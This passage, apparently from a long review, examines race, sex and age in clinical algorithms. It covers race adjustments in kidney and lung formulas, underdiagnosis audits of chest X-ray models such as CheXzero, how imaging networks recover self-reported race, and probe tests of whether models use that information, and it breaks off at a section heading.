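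Federal anti-discrimination rules do not ban race, sex or age as an input. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires health care organisations to make "reasonable efforts" to identify decision tools whose inputs measure these attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. Organisations had to comply by May 2025. The American College of Radiology described the government's plans for enforcement as unclear. In October 2025, a court voided some provisions of the wider rule, but the others remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

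### Arguments for and against using the attribute

The main argument for keeping race or sex in a formula is accuracy. If the same test result means different things in two groups, a formula that ignores the group will be wrong about at least one of them. This argument is strongest for sex, which the 2021 kidney formula still uses. A 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2 has an eGFR of 71, but a woman with the same age and creatinine has an eGFR of 53. An eGFR below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease, and applying the man's formula to her would miss that sign. Separate troponin thresholds for men and women have the same justification.

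Critics reply that race predicts physiology much less well than sex does. The kidney formula had only two racial categories, and it raised estimated kidney function by the same 16% for everyone in the "Black" category, whatever their ancestry, diet or muscle mass. The AAFP, a US association of family doctors, describes Glenda Roberts, a kidney patient who identifies as Black and learned from a DNA test that her ancestry was 48% African. She would have joined the transplant list sooner if doctors had classified her as white.

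Defenders of using race can answer that a crude input may still reduce the average error, and the validation results support them, because removing race from the creatinine formula widened the gap between groups. But adding cystatin C was a better solution, since it brought the gap back down to about 3 without using race. Doctors have little reason to guess the relevant biology from race when they can measure it directly. If they can't, removing race may reduce accuracy somewhat, and the decision depends on which errors do more harm.

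The other main objection is that a difference between groups may itself come from worse living conditions or worse care. The "healthy" people used to set lung standards may include Black people with undetected damage, for example from polluted air. A race adjustment would then treat the damage as normal. Similarly, a 2007 calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women a lower estimated chance of success, which could lead doctors to steer them towards another caesarean. If past attempts had failed partly because these women received worse care, the lower estimates would make that worse care a reason to offer them fewer attempts. The calculator has since dropped race, but this may not have changed much in practice. The Digital Medicine Society reports that a group of New York hospitals found they had barely used the calculator, yet race often influenced how their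 staff counselled women.

A defender of the adjustment could reply that a patient faces the same risk today whatever its cause, and that she deserves an accurate estimate. This argument is fair when the estimate informs her own choice, but weaker when the score is used to decide who gets care, because the adjustment then makes patients who received worse care in the past less likely to get care in future.

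Whether to use race in interpreting a lung test also depends on the test's purpose. Khazanchi and colleagues describe a 1974 study of 244 men that found no racial difference in the breathing capacity needed for a given level of exercise. Comparing someone with other people of his race is therefore the wrong way to judge whether he can do a physically demanding job. The comparison might still help detect early disease, but only if the reference group is truly healthy.

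Removing race from a model can also reduce the care Black patients receive. A widely used heart disease calculator estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors, and KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that this could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Without the race input, some would lose a preventive drug. Whether that harms them depends on whether the higher estimate was correct. Developers can check this by following patients and counting heart attacks and strokes in each group.

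### Why deleting the variable may not remove the information

Suppose developers agree that a model should not use race, and delete the column from their data. Let x be the remaining inputs, and let r_A(x) and r_B(x) be the recorded risks for patients in Groups A and B with those inputs. The most accurate prediction without the group is:

r(x) = P(A | x) × r_A(x) + P(B | x) × r_B(x)

Suppose the recorded risk is 12% in Group A and 24% in Group B, and the groups are the same size. If the model's other inputs don't indicate a patient's group, it predicts 18% for everyone. But if those inputs identify the group with 95% certainty, it predicts 0.95 × 24% + 0.05 × 12% = 23.4% for a patient who appears to belong to Group B, and 12.6% for one who appears to belong to Group A. These predictions differ by 10.8 percentage points, which is nearly all of the 12-point difference that the developers meant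 to remove.

Removing race from the kidney formula had a real effect because the remaining inputs, creatinine, age and sex, reveal little about race. A hospital record may contain postcode, insurance type, language and thousands of past diagnoses and payments, which can reveal much more. The cost-prediction algorithm favoured white patients even though race was not an input, and a chest X-ray has no race variable to remove.

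Information about race that a model recovers from its other inputs may do no harm if the difference in risk between groups is real, and it may help keep the scores calibrated in both groups. But if the difference comes from biased labels, the model will reproduce the bias even as its developers truthfully say that race is not an input. A rule about "input variables" could easily miss such a model.

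Removing race from a model's inputs can also make bias harder to see. Anyone could work out how the 1.159 in the 2009 kidney formula changed a patient's result and argue about whether it belonged there, but a neural network that infers race has no single number that people can check this way.

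## Unequal error rates in models that read medical images

Researchers usually start checking whether a neural network that reads X-rays treats groups unequally by running it on X-rays from patients whose diagnoses are already recorded. They then compare how often it misses disease in each group. These audits have repeatedly found that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference is due to the models themselves.

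### How an underdiagnosis audit works

Audits of chest X-ray models often focus on the output "no finding", which means that the model detected no disease. The main worry is that, if a hospital uses the model for triage, an ill patient labelled "no finding" will go to the back of the queue. A patient labelled with the wrong disease will still see a doctor, who may correct the mistake.

The auditors apply one threshold for the "no finding" score to everyone. They treat the records as correct about who is ill and calculate the underdiagnosis rate for each group, such as women or Black patients. They also calculate it for intersections of groups, such as Black women, because the rate for all women can hide a much higher rate for some of them. They usually calculate the overdiagnosis rate too, the share of healthy patients the model labels as ill.

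Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues carried out the first large audit of this kind in 2021. They trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health. They also trained a network on all three combined (707,626 images). The networks received only the images, not the patients' race, sex, age or insurance.

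In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert, but men and patients over 80 had the highest rates in the NIH collection. Only 1% of the NIH images come from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, so this exception may not mean much.

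The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labelling these patients healthy, because a model that was only less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. However, a healthy label was more likely to be correct for women and young people, because fewer of them were ill.

### A model compared with radiologists

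These networks learned from disease labels, which may carry doctors' biases. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, audited CheXzero, a vision-language model trained without such labels. It learned to match MIMIC-CXR images with the reports that radiologists had written about them. To look for pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Yang and colleagues tested it on the three US collections as well as PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam.

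On 666 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, the model CheXzero was about as accurate as three board-certified radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.94 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.92 for both lung opacity and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). But its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than the radiologists' average gaps between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and between Black and white patients. The difference between the model's gap and the radiologists' was especially large for Black women compared with white men.

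This comparison is less certain than it looks. About 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients, so a typical sample of 666 would include about 36 of them, and fewer with any given disease. So few patients could not justify the paper's p-values, which are as small as 10^−206. The test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent observations. The correct answers also came from other radiologists, so mistakes that radiologists share would not count as errors.

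The other tests used more images. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often, and it underdiagnosed Black women at an even higher rate. The gap between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 was about 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with an ordinary network trained on disease labels, which had nearly the same AUROC for "no finding". CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR but usually larger ones on the other four collections. So training without disease labels did not reliably make the model fairer, and a small gap at one hospital did not guarantee a small gap elsewhere.

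Among 48 PadChest findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well, the gap between women and men was above 5 points for 31 and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was above 20 points for 45 findings. For tracheostomy tubes it was 100 points, meaning the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed this finding, so the most extreme gaps may come from a handful of patients.

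Yang and colleagues also tested how well CheXzero's internal representations predict a patient's demographic attributes. They chose 480 MIMIC-CXR images, balanced by sex, age and race, and trained a probe to predict these attributes. The AUROC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for being aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for being Black and 0.83 for being a Black woman. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, looked at the same images. They were fairly good at recognising sex, much worse at age, and barely better than chance at race. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The result shows that CheXzero encodes these attributes, but not that it uses them to detect disease.

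### Skin tone

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications and found true positive rates that differed between groups by 6 to 28 percentage points in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The studies defined these differences too inconsistently to average them.

Alluhaibi cites a meta-analysis in which skin disease models had an AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so changing the decision threshold would not close this gap. One likely cause is that the training images mostly show lighter skin. The Fitzpatrick scale is a weak measure of skin tone, because it was never meant as a general scale and researchers have questioned how consistently people apply it.

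A newer audit, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign and found no statistically significant difference by skin type in any of them. However, only 689 of the 5,000 test images showed the two darkest skin types, and the audit would usually have missed an AUROC gap smaller than about 0.074. Its results therefore don't contradict the gap of 0.07 in the meta-analysis.

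### How a gap can arise without a biased model

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the 2021 audit could not show that the models were biased, because the groups differed in age and how much disease they had. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applies to 21% of Black women and 15% of white women under 40, but to only 9% and 7%, respectively, of those over 40.

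An invented example shows how this can create a gap. Suppose that, at every age, 80% of patients with clear-looking X-rays are healthy, as are 5% of those with abnormal-looking ones. The model calls every clear-looking X-ray "no finding" and ignores everything else about the patient.

| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays that look clear | 200 | 400 |
| Ill patients | 40 + 760 = 800 | 80 + 570 = 650 |
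| Underdiagnosis rate | 40/800 = 5% | 80/650 = 12% |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 40/200 = 20% | 30/350 = 9% |

The model gives the same result for identical X-rays, but it misses more than twice as large a share of ill patients in the younger group as in the older one, because more of the younger group's ill patients have X-rays that look clear. The younger group also has less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this combination as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. A racial group with more young patients would show the same pattern even if race made no difference.

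Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested whether such differences explain the gaps. They left the models unchanged but resampled the test images so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and the same disease prevalence. The table shows the share of ill patients the model called "no finding" and the share of pleural effusions it missed.

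| Error and collection | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill but called "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill but called "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Missed pleural effusion, CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Missed pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

The gap for "no finding" vanished in CheXpert and shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR, but the gap for pleural effusion did not shrink. The make-up of the test set therefore seems to explain most of the "no finding" gap, but something else must explain the missed effusions. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show which mattered most for "no finding". Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race to detect disease, but they warned that their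 methods could miss a weak effect.

The researchers also tested each model on the other hospital's patients, and the gaps stayed almost the same. They took this as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients rather than from what each model had learned. That is plausible but not conclusive, because both models were trained on US hospital records labelled by the same software and could have picked up the same bias.

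Other models have also detected pleural effusion less well in some patient groups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It found that models built on a large pretrained network performed 10.7% to 11.6% worse than their own average at detecting effusions in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% worse at detecting "no finding" in women.

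Even when the make-up of the test set fully explains a gap in error rates, the gap still puts patients at risk, because resampling the test set doesn't change which patients a hospital treats. Glocker and colleagues accept that a consistently higher error rate for "no finding" in some groups would leave them more likely to be underdiagnosed in practice.

An audit of errors can show that a model misses more disease in one group at a given threshold, but not why. Differences in age, less obvious disease, wrong labels, too few training examples and the model's use of race as a shortcut could each produce the same gap.

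### Labels extracted by software

Radiologists labelled only a small part of CheXpert by hand. For the rest, and for MIMIC-CXR, a rule-based program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, asked a radiologist to check 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the program had labelled "no finding". The label was right for only 64.1% of them. In a similar check of 1,000 Brazilian reports, described in *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, 70% of the "no finding" labels were right.

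When a model detects an illness missing from the label, it is penalized for overdiagnosis, just as it is penalized for detecting diseases that doctors did not test for. The underdiagnosis rate excludes such a patient because it covers only patients recorded as ill.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in label accuracy by sex or ethnicity. The program's errors are therefore unlikely to explain a large racial gap, although a check of about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity could miss a smaller difference. The errors could help explain a gap by age, because the labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, and the models also ranked older patients least accurately.

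The reports can be wrong too, so better software would not solve the whole problem. The radiologist who checked the labels read only the reports and could not catch any disease that the original radiologist had missed. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, a model that copies their mistakes can look fair, and Bernhardt and colleagues point out that an accurate model would look unfair. They argue that relabelling the images may be the only effective remedy.

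### One threshold for every group

The most extensive evidence on chest X-rays suggests that models usually rank patients about equally well in each racial group, and that gaps in error rates appear when the same threshold is used for everyone. Lotfinia and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of nine pretrained networks for each of 13 findings, which gave them 117 models. None had a significant racial difference in AUROC within either of the two hospitals that recorded race.

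False alarm rates differed between racial groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was significant in 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In CheXpert, it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 3 or 4.

Patient groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms for 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from white patients, but they detected only 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in white patients. The models seem to give Hispanic patients lower scores whether or not they are ill, so the same threshold flags fewer of them.

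Age does not fully explain the racial gap in false alarms, which remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when the researchers compared patients of similar ages at the same hospital with the same X-ray view. Racial imbalance in the pretraining images does not explain it either. The gap was about 9 or 10 false alarms per 100 whether the network had learned from ordinary images, had learned from racially balanced ones, or had random weights. However, the classifiers on top always learned from the ordinary images, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of balancing their training data.

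Lotfinia and colleagues do not claim that the AUROCs are equal, since in MIMIC-CXR they would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.08. They also show that auditors can easily find gaps that do not exist. Some patients have many X-rays, and a test that treats each image as a separate person exaggerates the evidence. When they shuffled the race labels between patients, so that any gap was due to chance, 52% of the differences in false alarms were still significant in a test that counted images, compared with 5%, the rate expected by chance, in a test that counted patients. The confidence intervals in the 2021 audit came from training the same network five times and testing it on the same patients, so they do not account for which patients happened to be in the test set.

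If the threshold is the problem, a hospital could set a different one for each group without retraining the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that this would easily equalise underdiagnosis, but it could widen the gap in overdiagnosis. The hospital would also have to know each patient's race and use it in the decision, and it would need many more thresholds to cover intersecting groups such as young Hispanic women.

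Zhang and colleagues compared several methods for making chest X-ray models fairer, and none did better for the worst-off group than training on equal numbers from each group. Some methods equalised the error rates, but only by making the model worse for every group.

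## How medical images reveal race, sex and age to a model

A model can use race as a shortcut only if the image contains information about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone, and the networks were highly accurate on several types of image. Radiologists had widely believed that medical images contain almost no information about race, because they can't see it themselves.

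### How accurately networks predict race

The study used nine datasets. The table shows how well the networks identified Black patients.

| Image | Patients in the dataset | AUROC on new patients from the same dataset | AUROC on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray (three datasets) | 53,073 to 90,518 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.91 | – |
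| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

Accuracy on chest X-rays barely fell when the network was tested on other datasets. It would have fallen much further if the network had relied on one hospital's markers or equipment.

Networks can also predict sex and age. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) reports AUROCs of about 0.99 for sex and 0.8 for age group on chest X-rays. The result for sex is less surprising, since radiologists can see differences between male and female chests.

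### Testing the obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues checked whether the networks were detecting something ordinary that differs between racial groups, mainly by trying to predict race from each suspected factor alone. If body weight explained the result, a model given only a patient's body-mass index (BMI) should do almost as well as one given the X-ray, but the BMI model's AUROC was 0.55. Disease labels gave at most 0.61, and networks still identified race in patients with "no finding". On mammograms, breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 with age added. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65.

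Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers also capped the brightness of each chest X-ray at 60%, which removes detail from the brightest areas. Networks trained on these images still predicted race with AUROCs of about 0.95, though some bone may have remained visible. Another possible explanation was that the effects of discrimination and stress build up over a lifetime and leave marks on the body. If so, race should be easier to detect in older patients, but the networks did about equally well at all ages.

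These tests rule out the recorded factors more convincingly than the physical traits behind them. For example, an X-ray shows where a patient's fat and muscle are, which BMI does not measure. Disease may also matter more than the 0.61 implies, because a network trained on data with equal disease distributions had an AUROC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left fewer training images, which could explain part of the drop.

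Bachina and colleagues tested whether a race model relies on age and sex. In one test set, every white patient was a man and every other patient was a woman. In another, it was the reverse. A race model that mainly detected sex would do well on one set and worse than chance on the other, but the AUROC fell only from about 0.93 to 0.87. The same test with age gave a drop from 0.93 to 0.85. They conclude that race prediction may work mainly through such features, but their results suggest a smaller role, because the model kept most of its accuracy when the relationship was reversed.

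### Looking for the signal in the image

The researchers then removed information from MIMIC-CXR images to see when the networks would fail. The networks still predicted race well from images that kept only broad shapes and from images that kept only fine detail. Some of the fine-detail images were so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, give more detailed results.

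| What the network saw | Group it identified | AUROC | AUROC with the whole image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 pixels | Black | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 40 × 40 pixels | Black | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Everything except one ninth of the image | White | 0.90–0.91 | 0.94 |
| One ninth from the top row | White | 0.87–0.88 | 0.94 |
| The bottom-centre ninth | White | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Only the lungs | Black | 0.74 | 0.94 |
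| Everything except the lungs | Black | 0.85 | 0.94 |

A model can identify race from many different parts of the image alone, and it doesn't need any particular one. The lower part of the image contains less information about race than the top. The lung results may be too low, because the researchers tested a network that had been trained only on whole images, not on images with the lungs cut out.

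The researchers also used Grad-CAM, a common method for producing attribution maps, which are heat maps that score how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Five radiologists examined the maps and found no consistent anatomical pattern. The researchers then covered the highlighted area of each X-ray with a rectangle and ran the network again. The AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so part of the signal lay outside the highlighted areas. The drop does not prove that the rest lay inside them, because an unfamiliar rectangle can make a network less accurate wherever it is placed. Covering random areas of the same size would help to separate the two effects.

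### Why a heat map can miss a signal that is spread out

Suppose a network divides an X-ray into 100 regions, and each region adds 0.04 to the log-odds that the patient is Black. The total is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98% if the starting odds are even. An accurate heat map would give each region 1% of the credit, so the whole image would be the same colour. Covering ten regions would reduce the total to 3.6 and the probability to 97%. Because software often rescales the colours to make the highest score red, tiny random differences could look like a meaningful hot spot.

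Repeated information makes it harder to find which parts of an image a network uses to recognise race. If any ninth of the image is enough, covering one ninth barely changes the prediction. A method that covers one area at a time would then score all nine close to zero, even though the network relies on them together.

Some of the signal for race may not be tied to any location in the image. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted the pixels of each shade of grey in an X-ray and discarded their positions. Models given only these counts could still predict race better than chance. The best reported AUROC is 0.77, but this may be an accuracy figure in the wrong column, since another model had an accuracy of 77% and an AUROC of 0.68 on the same data. Most other results were between 0.6 and 0.75. A heat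 map can't show that a network used the overall mix of greys, because it only marks locations.

Heat maps can be more useful when the signal is concentrated. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI scans, found that networks predicting race responded most to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. The researchers confirmed this by altering the images. Accuracy stayed high when they removed the heart but fell when they cropped the images tightly around it.

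### Camera settings and patient position

The way staff take an X-ray could also reveal race. Staff usually X-ray patients who can stand from back to front, but often X-ray those too ill to stand from front to back, at the bedside. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays, the direction becomes a clue to race.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that acquisition settings affect how models recognise race, and that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe settings such as the view as major contributors to race detection. A link with underdiagnosis is plausible because a model may give lower disease scores to one view. A single threshold would then miss more disease in whichever group has more X-rays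 of that view. Developers could correct this difference in scores without knowing anyone's race.

However, the view alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.98. For a yes/no clue that is present in a share a of one group and b of the other:

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

If 60% of Black patients and 40% of white patients had bedside X-rays, knowing whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside would predict race with an AUROC of only 0.60. An AUROC of 0.98 would require a gap of 96 percentage points between the two groups. Many small technical differences could together predict race more accurately, but Burns and colleagues limited this possibility by using images from one model of X-ray machine, with a fixed voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks that saw the full image still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.99. These controls did not cover every difference in how staff position patients.

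The X-ray view doesn't fully explain unequal errors either. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only X-rays with the same view from the same hospital, they still found racial gaps in false alarms in most of their models.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some further support for technical causes. The paper's AI system describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, and it attributed differences between racial groups to how the images were taken rather than to anatomy. But its top answer was correct only 47% of the time on a benchmark with known differences, so its explanation is better treated as a hypothesis.

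### What a probe measures

The networks in these experiments learned to predict race directly. A probe instead measures how much information about race remains in a model that learned to do something else. Researchers freeze that model and train only the probe. For a model with 1,024 internal numbers, h₁ to h₁₀₂₄, a typical probe for race is:

P(Black) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b)

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the weighted sum of the internal numbers, plus b, into a probability. The AUROC on new patients measures how well this sum separates the groups.

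Banerjee and colleagues probed a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR and identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86. The network had kept much of the information about race although nobody had trained it to. But they note that the knee X-ray network from the study of unexplained pain could not identify patients' race.

A probe can predict race accurately from a disease model's internal features even if learning about disease did not teach the model about race, because almost any network that preserves enough detail from an image will retain some information about race. Sutariya and Petersen point out that the disease models studied by Glocker and colleagues encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. A probe for race can also succeed by detecting something correlated with race, such as age.

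Probe scores also depend heavily on the test. Sutariya and Petersen got an AUROC of only 0.64 for race from a disease model trained on MIMIC-CXR. They used only frontal images, one per patient, and balanced four racial and ethnic groups across diseases in the test set. Cropping the images around the lungs left this score unchanged but lowered the CheXpert score from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Their claim that cropping is an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning seems too strong, because the average racial gap in diagnostic AUROC shrank only from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert and grew slightly on MIMIC-CXR.

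### When detectors disagree

A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the probe's weighted sum can miss complicated patterns. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) therefore built a toolkit with more than 20 detection methods and ran 13 of them on the internal numbers of several image models. Probes found sex in most of the models but missed race in all of them, while some other methods flagged both. On MIMIC-CXR, 5 of the 13 methods flagged race.

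Cajas and colleagues think the disagreement reflects how models store the information, with sex in a simple form and race in a more scattered one. This is possible, but false alarms could explain much of the disagreement. Three of the methods also flagged artificial data that contained no demographic signal. Without them, only 2 of 10 methods detected race on MIMIC-CXR. Another method, which often flagged the real data, gave a false alarm every time on artificial data with 512 numbers per image, and at least one of the real models used 768.

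The samples contained only about 1,500 to 2,000 images, and the toolkit reduces each result to a yes or no. Counting how many detectors agree is therefore useful only if researchers know how often each one gives a false positive. A probe can detect race in some chest X-ray models, as Yang and colleagues found with CheXzero.

### Tissue slides from 25 organs

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in pathology, using 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. A general-purpose pathology network turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. The researchers then trained a second network to combine the tiles and predict the patient's sex, age group or race.

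| Attribute | Mean AUROC across organs | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex (19 organs, excluding sex-specific ones and the breast) | 0.828 | Stomach, 0.970 | Pancreas, 0.594 |
| Age group | 0.733 | Breast, 0.882 | Pancreas, 0.545 |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | Skin, 0.793 | Pancreas, 0.526 |

The race figure is an average across five categories, including a mixed "Other" category that the networks could barely identify, so it cannot be compared directly with the chest X-ray results.

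Balancing the groups during training lowered the mean AUROCs by less than 0.02. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered them by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. Differences in diagnosis therefore seem to explain little of the signal, although the researchers grouped diagnoses fairly broadly.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to search the literature for possible causes. These include pigment in the outer layer of skin and differences in which patches of skin doctors biopsy, for race in skin samples, and different types of cancer and responses to infection, for sex in stomach samples. The researchers did not test these explanations. Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so technical differences between hospitals are a less likely cause. Only tests at other institutions can show whether the patterns hold outside Mount Sinai.

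### What remains unknown about race

Researchers still don't know what combination of features reveals race in a chest X-ray. Body composition, image settings and health differences could all contribute, and the mix may vary between hospitals. Taking X-rays of the same patients with different machines and settings would show how much these technical factors matter. To test the effect of body composition, researchers could match patients on fat and muscle measured from CT scans, which is much more precise than matching on BMI.

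It is also unclear how much the signal reflects genetic ancestry and how much it reflects the social and environmental differences associated with self-reported race. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring ancestry in future studies to help separate the two. Until researchers know the source, developers have no reliable way to remove the signal from an image while keeping the signs of disease. They can still test whether a model's diagnoses depend on the signal.

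## Testing whether a model uses the demographic information it encodes

A probe can predict a patient's race from the internal representations of some chest X-ray models, but that does not show that the information about race affects their diagnoses. To find out whether it does, researchers usually have to change either the information inside the model or the mix of patients they test it on, and see whether the errors change too.

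### Why a successful probe is not enough

Glocker and colleagues describe three ways in which a disease and an attribute such as race can be related inside a model. Predicting the two may require separate features, so that a model trained to detect the disease does not encode race. It may require the same features, combined differently. Or the two may be so closely aligned that predicting one also predicts the other. A probe for race fails in the first case and succeeds in the other two, but race can affect the diagnosis only in the third.

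A model with just two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, shows how this works. Suppose its disease score is h₁ + h₂, so the disease weights are w = (1, 1), and illness raises both numbers equally. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of (h₁, h₂) in Groups 1 and 0. The average difference in disease score between the groups is then:

w · (m₁ − m₀)

If m₁ is (3, 1) and m₀ is (1, 3), the groups differ by (2, −2). The effect on the disease score is 2 − 2 = 0, and the score averages 4 in both groups. A probe that calculates h₁ − h₂ still identifies the group perfectly, because it gets 2 for everyone in Group 1 and −2 for everyone in Group 0.

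Now suppose m₁ is (3, 3) instead. The groups differ by (2, 0), and patients in Group 1 get disease scores 2 points higher on average. The same probe still identifies everyone's group, so its AUROC is 1 in both cases, although group membership shifts the score only in the second.

Real networks can hold much more information that does not affect the diagnosis. If a network computes one disease score from 1,024 internal numbers, those numbers can vary in 1,023 independent directions without changing the score.

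Average scores can differ between groups even if the model doesn't use a shortcut, because a group in which more patients are ill should have a higher average. Researchers therefore need to compare patients with the same diagnosis, though one group may still have more severe disease. An average difference of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since the model could raise some patients' scores and lower others'.

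### Untrained networks and multitask training

Glocker and colleagues call their probe test SPLIT, for "supervised prediction layer information test". To see what a good result means, they ran it for race and sex on four networks, including one trained only on everyday photographs and an untrained one with random weights. The table shows the AUROC for identifying each racial group in CheXpert.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
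| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The model trained only on white patients could not have learned a link between race and disease, and the photograph network had not been trained on X-rays. The probe did about equally well on both, so its score cannot be used to infer what the main model learned from disease training. The results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for all three trained networks.

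The researchers then trained a network to predict disease, race and sex at the same time. If race or sex helped to predict disease, this multitask network should have detected disease better than a model trained to predict only disease. On CheXpert, its AUROC was 0.86 for both "no finding" and pleural effusion, compared with 0.87 for the disease-only model.

Race was harder to predict from the ordinary model than from the multitask one, with an average AUROC about 0.17 lower. This counts against the objection that multitask training had nothing to add because the ordinary model had already learned to encode race, since the two AUROCs should then have been similar.

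A bigger weakness of the multitask test is that a model could make full use of race and gain too little accuracy for anyone to notice. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients account for 23% of the scans labelled "no finding" and 17% of the others, so knowing whether a patient is Black predicts the label with an AUROC of only 0.53. A model that used race could still miss more disease in Black patients.

Glocker and colleagues also looked at the main directions in which the internal numbers varied. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, much as in the two-number model where group membership had no effect on the score. In the ordinary disease model, the researchers saw no pattern by race or sex, though younger patients clustered with "no finding".

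However, in statistical tests, the ordinary model's scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently in Black and white patients, even in a test set balanced by age and disease. Effusion is also the finding for which the racial gap in missed disease persisted after balancing. A race shortcut could explain both results, but so could milder disease or less accurate labels in one group.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

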